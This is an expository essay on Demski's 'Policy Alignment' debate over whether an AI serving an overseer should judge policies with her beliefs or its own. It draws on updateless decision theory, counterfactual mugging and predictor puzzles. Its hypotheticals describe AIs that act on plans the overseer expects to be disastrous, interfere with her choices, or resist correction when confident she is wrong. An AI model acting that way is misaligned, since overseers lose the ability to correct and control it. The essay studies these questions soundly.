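# Combining an Overseer's Values with an AI's Better-Informed Beliefs When Judging Policies

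## Two ways to score an AI's policy for someone else

When an AI acts on a person's behalf, an overseer has to judge whether it is acting well. The AI should serve the overseer's values. She also has beliefs about what its actions would lead to, but the AI's own beliefs are often better, because it may have read more, calculated further or watched the situation more closely. Judging what the AI should do requires both values and beliefs, since the worth of an action depends on how good its possible results are and how likely each of them is. The judgement uses the overseer's values, but it could use either her beliefs or the AI's, and on some questions that choice reverses the answer.

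The question took its present form in Abram Demski's blog post *Policy Alignment* (2018). The post grew out of conversations with the researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Armstrong, and Armstrong had challenged Demski to produce examples. Demski argued that an AI could know its overseer's values exactly, pursue them using its own beliefs, and still do things she would not want.

### Expected utility

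Both ways of judging are based on expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose when you are unsure what will happen. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, which is larger the more someone values that outcome. A probability function gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is. To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability given the act, and add up the products. According to the theory, you should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

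*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it is worth 5 to the walker in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. Taking it therefore scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three outcomes are instead worth 4, 8 and 2 respectively, their ranking is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, not just on how they rank.

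Beliefs influence the choice just as much. With the original utilities and a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella scores 7 and beats taking it. Two walkers who care about the same things will therefore choose differently if one expects rain and the other doesn't.

Utilities in this sense measure preference. They need not track money or pleasure, or be selfish, so an overseer can assign high utility to a stranger's recovery. Theorists often read the probabilities as degrees of belief, though the arithmetic works as well with objective chances or the confidence the evidence warrants. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rival theories, calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists risk aversion and imprecise probabilities among the challenges to it. The two rules below assume this theory but differ in whose probabilities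 they use.

### The two rules

An overseer who cannot watch every decision has to judge the AI's general way of behaving, usually called its policy. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define a policy as a function that maps an agent's history (everything it has done and observed so far) to its next action. A policy therefore also covers situations that never come up.

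Write π for a policy and s for a world, a complete way that things might turn out. H stands for the overseer (the human) and R for the AI (the robot). U_H(s) is how much the overseer values world s. P_H(s | π) is the probability she gives to s on the supposition that the AI follows π, and P_R(s | π) is the probability the AI gives to it. The rules are then:

Overseer-belief rule: choose the π that maximises Σₛ P_H(s | π) · U_H(s)

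Mixed rule: choose the π that maximises Σₛ P_R(s | π) · U_H(s)

Σₛ means "add up over all worlds s". Both sums use the overseer's utilities, and they differ only in that the first uses P_H and the second uses P_R. Demski defends the overseer-belief rule, which he first called policy approval and later policy alignment, against the mixed rule, which he calls value learning. An AI can't directly observe its overseer's beliefs or utilities, so Demski counts any attempt to approximate the first sum as policy alignment.

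Decision theorists disagree about what "on the supposition that" should mean. On the evidential reading, the fact that the AI follows π counts as evidence about everything, including matters already settled, while on the causal reading only the effects of following π count. The two readings lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. She has put $1 million in the closed box only if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000. Leaving it is strong evidence that the million is there, so the evidential reading favours leaving it. But your choice cannot change what is already in the box, so the causal reading favours taking both. Either reading can be used in either rule. Demski allows for the causal one where the overseer herself thinks causally.

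Each sum can score either whole policies before the evidence is in or single acts afterward. To score policies, we use a prior, the probabilities someone assigns before taking in the evidence at issue. To score acts, we replace π with an act, use the probabilities that the overseer or the AI holds after seeing the evidence, and pick the act with the highest total. Two sets of beliefs and two times of judging give four procedures, and an argument for one does not automatically apply to the others.

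### A plan that divides them

Suppose the AI has to decide now whether to carry out a plan it has made. To the overseer, success would be worth +100, failure −200, and not trying 0. If p is the probability of success, trying scores 100p − 200(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is above 2/3, the break-even probability. The overseer thinks the plan has a 50% chance of success, while the AI thinks it has a 90% chance.

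| Rule | Probability of success | Score for trying | Score for not trying | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer-belief rule | 50% | −50 | 0 | Leaves the plan alone |
| Mixed rule | 90% | +70 | 0 | Carries the plan out |

The two agree about how good success would be and how bad failure would be, but they disagree about a matter of fact. This disagreement changes the decision because their probabilities fall on opposite sides of 2/3. Many differences in belief don't change the decision. If she had said 70% and the AI 95%, the scores would have been +10 and +85, and the AI would have gone ahead under either rule.

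Where the difference matters, the overseer loses a lot by erring in either direction. If plans of this sort really succeed nine times in ten, an overseer whose AI passes up ten of them forgoes 700 on average. If they succeed half the time, she loses 500 on average when her AI tries ten of them. She cannot work out from these numbers alone which situation she is in. Her 50% is her estimate before she considers whether the AI's confidence is evidence about the plan. On a third view, her own beliefs about the AI determine when its figures should replace hers.

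### Choosing before the evidence

In the plan example, it makes no difference whether we judge the act now or the policy in advance, as long as the probabilities don't change. The standard example of a case where it makes a large difference is counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov posted on the web forum LessWrong (*Counterfactual Mugging*, 2009). Omega, a being that is perfectly honest and can predict what you would do in any situation, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and you could not have committed to paying in advance, because you first heard of the game after the toss.

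Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Once you know that the coin fell tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0. The sums of money and your values are the same in both calculations, and only your knowledge of how the coin fell has changed.

People's intuitions differ on whether to pay. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has argued that most people say yes if they imagine that Omega often makes such offers. Nesov has pointed out that the maxim "rationalists should win" might count against paying, since the person who pays on tails ends up poorer.

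Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), recommends paying. An updateless agent finds the policy that is best by its prior and then does whatever that policy prescribes in its situation, even if the act looks bad by its current beliefs. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts this with the standard causal and evidential theories, on which an agent picks the best act by its current beliefs. Such an agent refuses to pay Omega after the toss, though it would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. (For the causal agent, early enough means before Omega has made the model of it that the prediction relies on.) It can foresee that it will want to go back on its own plans.

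The conflict can arise without a supernatural predictor. Suppose Alice tells Bob that if he steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat takes effort and gains her nothing, so under standard game theory she should let it go. But if Bob rarely steals from people who carry out their threats, Alice is better off being such a person, because she will rarely have to follow through.

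An updateless agent still uses what it sees, because its policy takes evidence as an input. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the next ball is red and is scored on accuracy. The best policy, worked out before the first draw, is to divide the number of red balls left by the number of balls left, which gives 1/2 at the start and 4/9 if the first ball was red. Someone who revised their beliefs after every draw would give the same answers. An updateless agent differs from an ordinary learner only where what it would do in one situation affects what happens in another, as with Omega's prediction.

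Dai's original version of updateless decision theory uses the prior to score acts one at a time, while a later version scores entire policies. LessWrong's example is an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. An agent that scores its acts separately, and suspects that its counterpart would take $10, may take $10 to match. An agent that compares whole policies sees that "take $20 either way" is best. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the later version as a calculation that needs no input. The agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, keeps the best one, and from then on looks up the answer. Demski's formula scores the AI's acts for one state of knowledge at a time, and he mostly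 sets aside the difference between scoring acts and scoring policies.

### Why a choice of prior is a choice of behaviour

If an agent chooses its policy once, using a fixed prior, that prior helps determine everything it will ever do. In Omega's game, let q be the prior probability of heads. A policy of paying is worth 10,000q − 100(1 − q) dollars, which is positive whenever q is above 1/101, or just under 1%. An agent that starts at 50% therefore pays, while an agent that cares about money in the same way but starts out 99.5% sure of tails values the policy at about −$50 and refuses. Both have now seen the coin land tails and have the same evidence, but they act differently because they started with different probabilities. For the same reason, the two rules can direct an AI differently when the overseer and the AI have different priors.

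There is good reason to think that, with enough experience, an agent's starting beliefs stop mattering for pure prediction, but nothing similar holds for action. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) recall the known result that, for a very broad class of priors, switching from one to another changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. They then consider AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate and acts to maximise its expected reward. They prove that if the agent cares about a finite stretch of time, then for any policy there is a prior that still gives every such environment some probability, but under which following that policy is the only optimal thing to do.

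Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior by mixing an ordinary prior with one heavily weighted extra environment. This environment behaves just as the ordinary prior would lead the agent to expect while the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. If the agent gives this environment a weight of about 99% and rewards range from 0 to 1, departing from the policy is worth less than 0.01. The agent therefore follows the policy whenever it expects more than that from doing so. Following the policy never changes the 99% weight, because both hypotheses predict the same observations until the agent departs from it.

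Nobody would choose such a prior on purpose. The theorem shows that an agent's values and experience do not always determine its behaviour, because its initial beliefs can matter too, but it does not show that reasonable priors lead to wildly different behaviour. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can ease the problem, since an agent that sometimes departs from its policy will find out whether the punishment is real. In the example, exploring would mean trying the plan, at the risk of losing 200.

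## The case for scoring by the overseer's own beliefs

Demski's argument for the overseer-belief rule begins with what a rational person wants from a helper. If we set aside human irrationality and limits on thinking time, he writes in *Policy Alignment*, she wants the helper to do what she prefers. What she prefers depends on what she expects, and she can only form expectations with her own probabilities. If she has to choose which of two AIs to switch on, she will pick the one she thinks would bring about the better outcome. Someone else's estimates can affect her choice only if she has reason to believe them, in which case her own estimates already reflect them.

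Judged by her own beliefs and values, the overseer can't do better than the overseer-belief rule. It selects the policy with the highest Σₛ P_H(s | π) · U_H(s), so any policy the mixed rule selects scores the same or lower on that sum. This holds as long as the AI's policy takes everything the AI knows as input, so that the available policies include ones that use its knowledge. One commenter predicted that people would easily find cases where Demski's rule goes wrong. Demski agreed, but he expected cases against the mixed rule to be even easier to find, because his own rule provably does what an overseer with coherent beliefs and values would want.

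The proof is short because it takes the overseer's expectations as the standard of success. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the post with Demski in the comments, had a different standard in mind, and first read Demski as claiming that an AI could optimise the overseer's true utility function perfectly and still be misaligned. Demski corrected him, saying that the claim concerns an AI that optimises that function in expectation, according to some prior. No agent can see the results of its actions in advance, so every agent has to maximise expected utility instead of utility itself, and a bad prior makes expected utility a poor guide to actual utility.

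They then considered an AI that somehow has both her true utility function and a perfect prior, one that matches the actual universe. Shah would be happy with that AI even if it could not justify its beliefs to anyone. Demski's view was that people would have no reason to trust it. They might reasonably think it overconfident and want to shut it down, and he would call it aligned only if it could explain, in a way they understood, why its prior must be right. He did not necessarily object to Shah's standard, but it was not the one he meant. Shah himself thought the standard reasonable but doubted that anyone could meet it in practice. What Demski wants is an AI that people have good grounds to trust. (He has a further reason for keeping her beliefs in the sum, which is that her choices may not reveal where her beliefs end and her values begin.)

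### The overseer as an earlier self

Demski modelled his rule on updateless decision theory, in which an agent carries out the policy that was best by its original prior, whatever it learns later. This keeps the agent consistent with its earlier self. Demski puts the overseer in the place of the earlier self and the AI in the place of the later one. The AI may come to know far more than the overseer, but it still does what she would have chosen for an AI in that position.

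Demski also uses the analogy to construct cases against the mixed rule. He takes a problem in which extra knowledge leads a later self to do something the earlier self would have wanted to prevent, and gives that knowledge to the AI. To keep the comparison fair, he supposes that the mixed-rule AI is also updateless. It chooses by its own prior, P_R, and knows U_H from the start. If it updated in the ordinary way, it would do badly on these problems whatever its prior, and a critic could blame its decision theory rather than the mixed rule.

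The argument from analogy is only as strong as the case for updatelessness, and Demski told a commenter that he did not entirely accept updateless decision theory. Martín Soto, discussing his post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), granted that updatelessness is exactly right for someone who has a prior and simply wants to maximise expected value according to it. But he thought updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they coordinate less well with each other and partly because of trapped priors, which are starting beliefs that experience cannot change. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is an extreme example. An overseer who uses her own prior to choose her AI's policy risks building her trapped beliefs into that policy.

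The analogy is also imperfect because an earlier self usually has good reason to trust a later one, which has the same starting beliefs and more evidence. An overseer may have no such reason to trust an AI, whose starting beliefs may be unrelated to hers. This gives her more reason than an earlier self has to insist on her own probabilities.

### A digit of pi

Demski's first case is a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Nesov proposed it in 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up to his original post. Omega says it has worked out the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid on an even digit.

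Unlike a coin toss, a digit of pi could not have turned out differently. Nesov thought this difference should not matter. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit is as unsure of it as of a coin toss, and Omega can still work out what they would do in the other case. It does this by reversing only the result of their decision procedure's check on whether the digit is odd, then seeing what the procedure does next.

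In Demski's version, the AI starts with a database of theorems that includes the first million digits of pi, and he counts this database as part of its prior. The overseer knows at most a hundred digits. She considers odd and even equally likely, so she values a policy of paying at $4,950, just as with the coin. The AI's prior assigns probability 0 to an odd digit, so the AI values the same policy at −$100 and refuses to pay, although it is updateless and has her values exactly right. If Omega approaches her instead, the AI may try to stop her from taking part, as far as it can without violating her other values.

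Shah thought the AI would be right to do so. If it knows the overseer will lose money, it should protect her, and if she knew that it knew the digit, she should not want it to pay. He suggested that the argument might be that one should pay whenever Omega was uncertain about the digit when it devised the game, but the AI could follow that reasoning too. Demski answered that Omega and the person whose prior is used must both be uncertain, because a prior that already predicts the request for money gives no reason to agree to it. He also conceded that his example would not persuade anyone who rejects paying in counterfactual mugging generally. Shah still found it strange that an overseer who knew the digit would refuse to pay, while an overseer who knew only that her AI knew the digit would want the AI not to interfere.

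A commenter on Nesov's post questioned the set-up itself, asking what Omega would do if the bet were on whether 0 is even. The commenter concluded that there is no objective fact about what you would do if a mathematical truth were false, so Omega's answer would depend on how someone had programmed it. The LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that an agent with a fixed prior over mathematical statements has to keep paying even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. An AI that follows the overseer-belief rule is in this position from the start.

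Demski has since come to share some of this unease. In his August 2024 post *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Omega returns every week and makes the same request based on the same coin toss. If the agent values each dollar equally, paying every week is a good policy by its prior for the same reason that paying once is, so an updateless agent never stops. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for giving up so much for a world that never came about, and more so if the game used a digit of pi. He considers, but does not endorse, a requirement that an agent eventually act on any particular fact it has learned. An AI that had to meet this requirement would eventually stop paying Omega, no matter how its overseer's prior scored the policy.

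### The predictor's box

Shah did not accept that anyone should pay Omega, so Demski offered him a different case in the comments on *Policy Alignment*. Omega places a box in front of the AI. The AI can press a button to take either all of the money inside or half. Omega has put in $1,000 if it predicted that the AI would take half, and $10 otherwise. Omega's program is fairly simple and quick, and the AI has more computing power, but Omega can still predict the AI's choice by reasoning from stronger mathematical axioms.

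| Omega's prediction | Money in the box | AI takes half | AI takes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will take half | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 |
| AI will take all | $10 | $5 | $10 |

If Omega predicts correctly, an AI that takes half gets $500 and an AI that takes all gets $10. An overseer who doesn't know what is in the box, but thinks Omega is right with probability p whichever the AI takes, values taking half at 500p + 5(1 − p) dollars and taking all at 10p + 1,000(1 − p). If her p is above about 67%, she values taking half more, so an AI that follows the overseer-belief rule takes half and gets $500 if Omega predicted correctly.

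Now suppose that the AI follows the mixed rule. Because Omega's program is simple, there is a short proof of what it does, and Demski supposes that this proof is already in the database that forms part of the AI's prior. The AI therefore treats the amount in the box as settled before it considers what to do. Taking all the money gets $1,000 instead of $500 if the box holds $1,000, and $10 instead of $5 if it holds $10, so the AI takes all of it. Omega predicts this and puts in $10. Being updateless doesn't help, because the amount is already settled in the AI's prior.

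Demski actually wrote in his comment that the overseer-belief AI might well take "all the money" here. This looks like a slip, since the argument requires it to take half, and Shah asked whether he had meant that.

Researchers had already studied this kind of problem, usually under the name "agent simulates predictor". The philosopher and computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version based on Newcomb's problem. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two formal versions, in which the agent and the predictor both act by searching for mathematical proofs. One of them uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the other ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger, and can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true.

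- If the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor has the greater search power, the agent can prove that the predictor will get its choice right. It can therefore prove that taking only the closed box brings $1 million. It takes only that box and finds it full.
- If the agent has the greater search power and the predictor has the stronger axioms, the agent can follow the predictor's whole calculation and prove what is in the closed box. Whatever the amount, it can then prove that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor proves that it will do this and leaves the closed box empty.

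The second result supports Demski's claim that more computing power can leave an agent worse off, but it applies to one way of making decisions. A commenter also pointed out that this agent cannot prove the predictor's axioms consistent, so one could argue that it is right to take both boxes.

Shah gave the same reply to the box case as to the others. He thought the case shows that the AI is bad at optimising the overseer's utility function, not that the function is the wrong target. In his view, decision theory is meant to work out how to optimise a utility function properly. He also objected to putting the proof in the prior. What Omega does depends on what the AI does, so a proof of Omega's action also fixes the AI's action and leaves the AI nothing to decide. If the proof is not in the prior, an AI that follows the mixed rule with a good decision theory can get the $500.

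Demski replied that the AI might not realise that the proof fixes its own choice, particularly if Omega reasons from different axioms. The AI could then know Omega's prediction and still be unsure what it will do itself, and its probabilities could no longer reflect the connection between the prediction and its choice. He agreed that leaving out the proof would work if the AI removed only that proof and kept enough other knowledge to understand the game. The difficulty is finding a general way to decide what to leave out.

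### Priors that know too little

Demski had already tried one way of doing this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), which uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses its rough early beliefs to choose a policy for how to use the much better beliefs it reaches later. If the agent chooses its policy before it can compute the digit of pi, it chooses to pay Omega. If it chooses before it can work out the predictor's output, it also does well against the predictor.

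This method uses only the agent's own probabilities, so it supports Shah's view that a mixed-rule AI with a better decision theory could pass these tests. But someone has to decide how long the inductor runs before the agent picks a policy. If it runs too long, the agent already knows the digit. If it stops too early, the agent's beliefs are chaotic and the agent has to take crazier possibilities seriously. Demski called the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on when to stop.

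The second case in *Policy Alignment* shows what can happen if the AI starts with too little knowledge. The AI is given the Solomonoff prior, which spreads probability over every world a computer could simulate, favours those with short programs, and contains nothing specific to Earth. Some very strange worlds may get more probability than ours. Demski imagines one full of Omegas who offer to maximise U_H in their own world if the AI pursues alien values in most universes, including ours.

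An updateless AI may accept the bargain. Suppose its prior makes the Omegas' world ten times as probable as Earth, and the bargain loses 20 units of the overseer's utility on Earth and gains 5 units in the Omegas' world. If w is Earth's prior probability, the bargain's expected value is 10w × 5 − w × 20 = 30w, which is positive. The AI still accepts after observing that it is on Earth, because it chose its policy using the prior. If the overseer considers the Omegas' world a million times less probable than Earth, the expected gain is negligible by her probabilities, and an AI that uses them refuses. Such an AI would accept only if she would approve of the bargain herself.

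Demski did not think this particular bargain was very likely, but a prior this broad seems likely to contain something similar. His 2024 post gives a simpler example, in which an agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up on Earth and a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World. The lizards richly reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to act on their latest beliefs and refuse to pay Omega. Being willing to pay is worth $4,950 on Earth, so if the lizards' reward is worth more than that, an updateless agent refuses to pay Omega even after it finds itself on Earth.

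Both of these failures require a broad prior and an agent that never updates. An agent that updates would notice that it was on Earth and stop caring about lizards and distant Omegas, but it would also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. If we want an AI that pays Omega and ignores the lizards, it has to be updateless about some things and not others, and we need some way to choose which. Demski proposes using the human prior, which includes what the overseer knows about Earth but leaves out the digits of pi she doesn't know. An imaginary critic in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* states the idea as "We should use exactly our own prior."

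This at least gives a definite answer that people have reason to care about. It doesn't ensure that the AI ends up richer. If the overseer had read the proof about Omega's program but failed to see its connection with her AI's choice, her AI would take everything in the box and get $10.

### Plans the overseer would not trust

Demski's third case is a sharper version of the earlier example of a plan on which the overseer and the AI disagree, and it involves no predictors or distant worlds. The AI thinks the plan will very likely turn out well, the overseer thinks it will very likely turn out badly, and they have no time to test who is right. With the same payoffs as before (+100 for success, −200 for failure), if the AI puts the chance of success at 95% and she puts it at 5%, the plan scores +85 by its beliefs and −185 by hers. The mixed-rule AI would therefore carry out a plan that she expects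 to be a disaster. Demski thinks the AI should leave the plan alone, as it would if it followed her beliefs.

Demski anticipated the objection that such a clash should never happen, because people want a say in big decisions about their future and an AI that knows their values would set up safeguards well beforehand. One could go further and argue that if the overseer wants the AI to act on her beliefs, this wish is part of U_H, so a mixed-rule AI would turn itself into one that scores policies by her beliefs. Demski doubted this but was not sure. The argument would not hold for every overseer. For instance, someone who cares only about how much money she ends up with would care whose beliefs the AI used only if that affected the amount.

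Because the case involves nothing unusual, it matters more in practice than the first two. But we can't tell from it who is right about the plan. Shah's general reply also applies here: we dislike the AI's behaviour in such stories because we have good reason to think it unreliable, and an unreliable AI fails to optimise the overseer's utility function. Demski can agree and still ask what the AI should do in the meantime. The overseer has to decide whether to build or run the AI before anyone knows if its confidence is justified, and she can rely only on her own view of its reliability.

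Demski gave a shorter example in 2020. Suppose the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, and the overseer doesn't trust that belief. Even if the AI has her utility function exactly right, it can make plans she doesn't trust. If she wants to end hunger, it might spend her savings on a mission to collect the cheese. Demski argued that this is a real problem for her and that her distrust need not be dogmatic. He concluded that learning the overseer's prior is as much a part of alignment as learning her values.

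The example is persuasive partly because readers know the AI is wrong. If its strange belief were true, the overseer would be blocking a good plan. But she can't tell which of the AI's surprising beliefs are true just from the fact that they surprise her, and a rule that lets the AI act on all of them also lets it act on the false ones.

### Accepting correction

Demski also suggested, under a heading he marked as very speculative, that his rule might make an AI more corrigible, meaning more willing to let people correct it or shut it down. If a mixed-rule AI is highly confident in its plan, it can conclude that the people opposing it are being irrational, and resist them for the sake of their own values. An AI that follows the overseer-belief rule can be equally confident and still let them correct it, because it may think those people would want it to accept correction on principle.

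Nothing in the rule ensures that the AI will conclude that its overseer wants to be able to correct it, and it may conclude the opposite. Demski wondered whether designers could add a bias, so that the AI would need a lot of evidence before deciding that people did not want it to accept correction in a particular case. Shah agreed that an AI optimising the true utility function probably would not be corrigible. He saw no theoretical problem with that, because he regarded corrigibility as an easier goal to aim for and not as a requirement for every aligned AI.

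### What the rule needs

Demski thinks his rule carries much less danger of the same clashes, even though the AI still needs its own beliefs (P_R) to estimate its overseer's probabilities (P_H). The AI uses P_R only to estimate P_H and her values (U_H). If it knows she would strongly object to a plan, it drops the plan, even if its own beliefs strongly favor it. The rule goes wrong only if the AI is mistaken about her, whereas a mixed-rule AI can go wrong by being mistaken about her values or anything else that affects how its plans turn out.

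Learning the overseer's beliefs accurately is still difficult. The AI needs her probabilities on every subject relevant to its decisions, including many she has never thought about. Demski acknowledges that people's beliefs are probably incoherent, so the AI would have to separate her real beliefs from her irrationality, just as it must with her values. In 2020 he added that he means the prior people would endorse on reflection, which may differ from anything the AI could extract from their behaviour or their brains.

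*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives a reason not to treat the overseer's prior as a fixed point of view. In its example, designers have narrowed the human prior to two candidates and can't tell which is correct, but the AI will be able to. If the AI is updateless about this question too, it will act forever on a 50–50 mixture of the two, which could be catastrophic by the standard of the correct one. It should therefore find out which is correct and discard the other. Demski then applies the same reasoning to people, who are still working out which prior they endorse. So an AI that follows his rule has to keep learning which prior the rule starts from.

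The rule also requires the overseer to have an opinion about the policies she judges, and these may be too large for that. Even a very simple AI that makes ten yes-or-no observations and then picks one of two actions could observe 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, so it has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, a number with 309 digits. Demski's formula makes this easier by taking one state of knowledge at a time, so the overseer only has to say what she would expect from each action in that state. But the state may include a huge stream of data, parts of which no human could understand, and her prior may leave out possibilities that turn out to be important.

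Demski answers that the AI should choose among compact, abstract descriptions of policies, much as his 2017 method chooses among short programs. He did not find this entirely satisfactory. An overseer can fail to understand even a short program, and it is unclear what would count as a correct description of a policy in terms she can follow. Critics also worried that such an AI could never use knowledge its overseer lacks. Demski replied that she can approve a policy of acting on the AI's findings if she trusts how it reaches them. But his 2024 post notes that size is a problem here too, because to consider all the ways the AI's beliefs might turn out, her own beliefs would have to contain a model of them, and the AI's may be at least as large as hers.

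## The case for using the AI's better beliefs

The main attraction of the mixed rule is that it lets the overseer benefit from knowledge she doesn't have. In the comments on *Policy Alignment*, Shah gave the example of an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers, perhaps from running a very complex simulation of the world, but can't explain this to the overseer. As far as she knows, buying a ticket is a waste of money, but Shah thought the AI should buy one for her anyway. He would have preferred it to explain first if it could, since she would then want the ticket too.

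Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2, the prize is $1 million, and an ordinary ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning. At those odds, the expected value of buying a ticket is 10 cents minus $2, or −$1.90. If the AI is 99% sure its numbers will win, the expected value by its beliefs is $989,998.

Demski answered that it depends on what the overseer thinks of the AI's beliefs about lotteries. If she thinks they are well calibrated (what the AI calls 99% likely happens about 99% of the time), she will like a policy of buying tickets in such cases, and an AI that follows her beliefs will buy. If she thinks they are badly calibrated, she has no reason to want the ticket, and Demski saw no sense in building an AI that buys it no matter how deluded she thinks the AI is. Shah took this to mean that an AI that knew the numbers but had no chance to explain shouldn't buy.

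With these prices, though, the two rules disagree only if the overseer is extremely suspicious of the AI, or if it has never occurred to her that an AI could work out the numbers. The ticket is worth buying if its chance of winning is above 1 in 500,000. If she gives even a 1% chance that the AI is right when it is this confident, she values the ticket at almost $10,000.

The way the lottery is set up also favours the mixed rule. Readers know that the AI is right about the lottery, just as they know that it is wrong about the moon being made of cheese, and a mistake would cost only $2. The earlier plan breaks even only if the AI has a two-thirds chance of being right, so a 1% chance is far too low.

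### Outcomes the overseer cannot foresee

Another commenter objected to a helper that does what its owner thinks she would prefer, arguing that anyone who wanted that could build a machine that follows orders. The point of a smarter helper, the commenter wrote, is that it "can achieve outcomes I can't foresee in ways I can't think up." The commenter wanted the AI to do whatever would leave them happiest with the state of the world afterwards, but admitted that this gets difficult if the AI's actions change what they want. *The Value Learning Problem* likewise attributes the usefulness of a superintelligent machine to its ability to find plans its programmers never imagined, but adds that this ability can also produce side effects they never imagined.

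Shah had a similar worry. In *Alignment Newsletter #13*, Shah (2018) summarized Demski's post as arguing for imitation learning, where an AI copies what a person does, over inverse reinforcement learning, where it works out what the person is trying to achieve and pursues that. He called this reading a "strawman". The two methods differ when the AI and the person know different things, and an AI that only copies can't do better than the person. In the comments, Shah asked how an AI that followed Demski's rule could outperform people at all. He would usually answer that the AI has better estimates of what will happen, but the rule seemed to take away that advantage.

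Demski replied that the AI could still do things its overseer would never think of, by using its greater computing power to search for plans that score well by her probabilities and utilities. Another commenter mentioned iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to train an AI to imitate a person who has help from copies of an earlier AI, and then repeat the process. Such a system resembles Demski's proposal and could become very good at chess or Go.

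But searching harder with the overseer's beliefs also makes the AI more likely to choose a plan that she overrates. Shah's newsletter summarises *Optimization Amplifies*, a post by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, which points out that the largest of a million random draws from a bell curve is almost certain to lie at least four standard deviations above the average. Suppose an AI considers a million worthless plans, and the overseer's estimates of their value contain random errors that follow a bell curve. She will almost certainly overrate the plan that looks best to her by at least four standard deviations. If the AI's own errors are half as large, it will typically overrate the plan that looks best to it by half as much. So better beliefs help the AI to avoid bad plans as well as to find good ones.

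Demski illustrated a partial defence of his rule with an AI that contains a planning program. The AI uses the program and tells the overseer the answers if she trusts it to solve her problems at work without causing others, but not if she expects it to produce plans that only look good on paper. Demski was not fully satisfied with this defence, since the overseer may easily be wrong about which programs to trust.

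Another objection concerned what it means for the AI to tell the overseer an answer. In the lottery example, she thinks well of the act "write down the winning numbers" but poorly of the act "write down 4, 17, 23, 31 and 38", even when these are the same act. The commenter who raised this thought the AI should score the specific answer, which would get a low score, so the AI would never give it to her. If the AI is allowed to score "give her the right answer" instead, it is hard to see why it should not also be allowed to score "do the right thing", and then nothing would restrain it. Demski said he would try to write a proof that his AI could do what he claimed.

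His formula might solve this problem, because it scores an act together with what the AI knows when it acts. The overseer can then judge "write down these five numbers after a reliable program has produced them". This works if she understands the description of the AI's state well enough to see that the program is reliable. The mixed rule doesn't require her to understand that description, because the AI already knows which numbers are right.

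### Good results and good reasons

Shah's position is clearest in the limiting case where the AI has the overseer's true utility function and its beliefs match the actual universe. For each policy, the AI gives probability 1 to what would happen. The mixed rule's sum then has only one term, the value of that outcome to the overseer, and no rule can do better than choosing the policy with the highest value. This argument has the same form as Demski's proof that no rule can beat his when judged by the overseer's own beliefs, because each shows that a rule is unbeatable when judged by the probabilities it uses.

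Demski objected that people would have no reason to trust this AI, and Shah answered that he would be content with it anyway. Shah was judging the AI by how things turn out, while Demski was judging it by what the overseer has reason to accept, given what she knows. If she blocks a plan that would have worked, the result is worse for her, but she may still have decided sensibly.

Suppose the overseer has to choose between two AIs that both report being 99% sure of their plans. One has perfect beliefs and the other is deluded, but she can't observe any difference between them. Although she would do better to run the one with perfect beliefs, any rule she can follow has to treat the two alike. This is a good reason not to defer to an AI merely because its beliefs might be perfect, but it doesn't justify sticking to her first estimate.

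An AI with good but imperfect beliefs also lacks the guarantee that perfect beliefs provide. More accurate beliefs usually lead to better decisions, but they can lead to a worse one when the remaining error puts the estimate on the wrong side of the break-even point. In the plan example, suppose the true chance of success is 65%, just below break-even, and the AI believes it is 90% while the overseer believes it is 30%. The AI is closer to the truth, but it would wrongly try the plan, while the overseer would rightly leave it alone.

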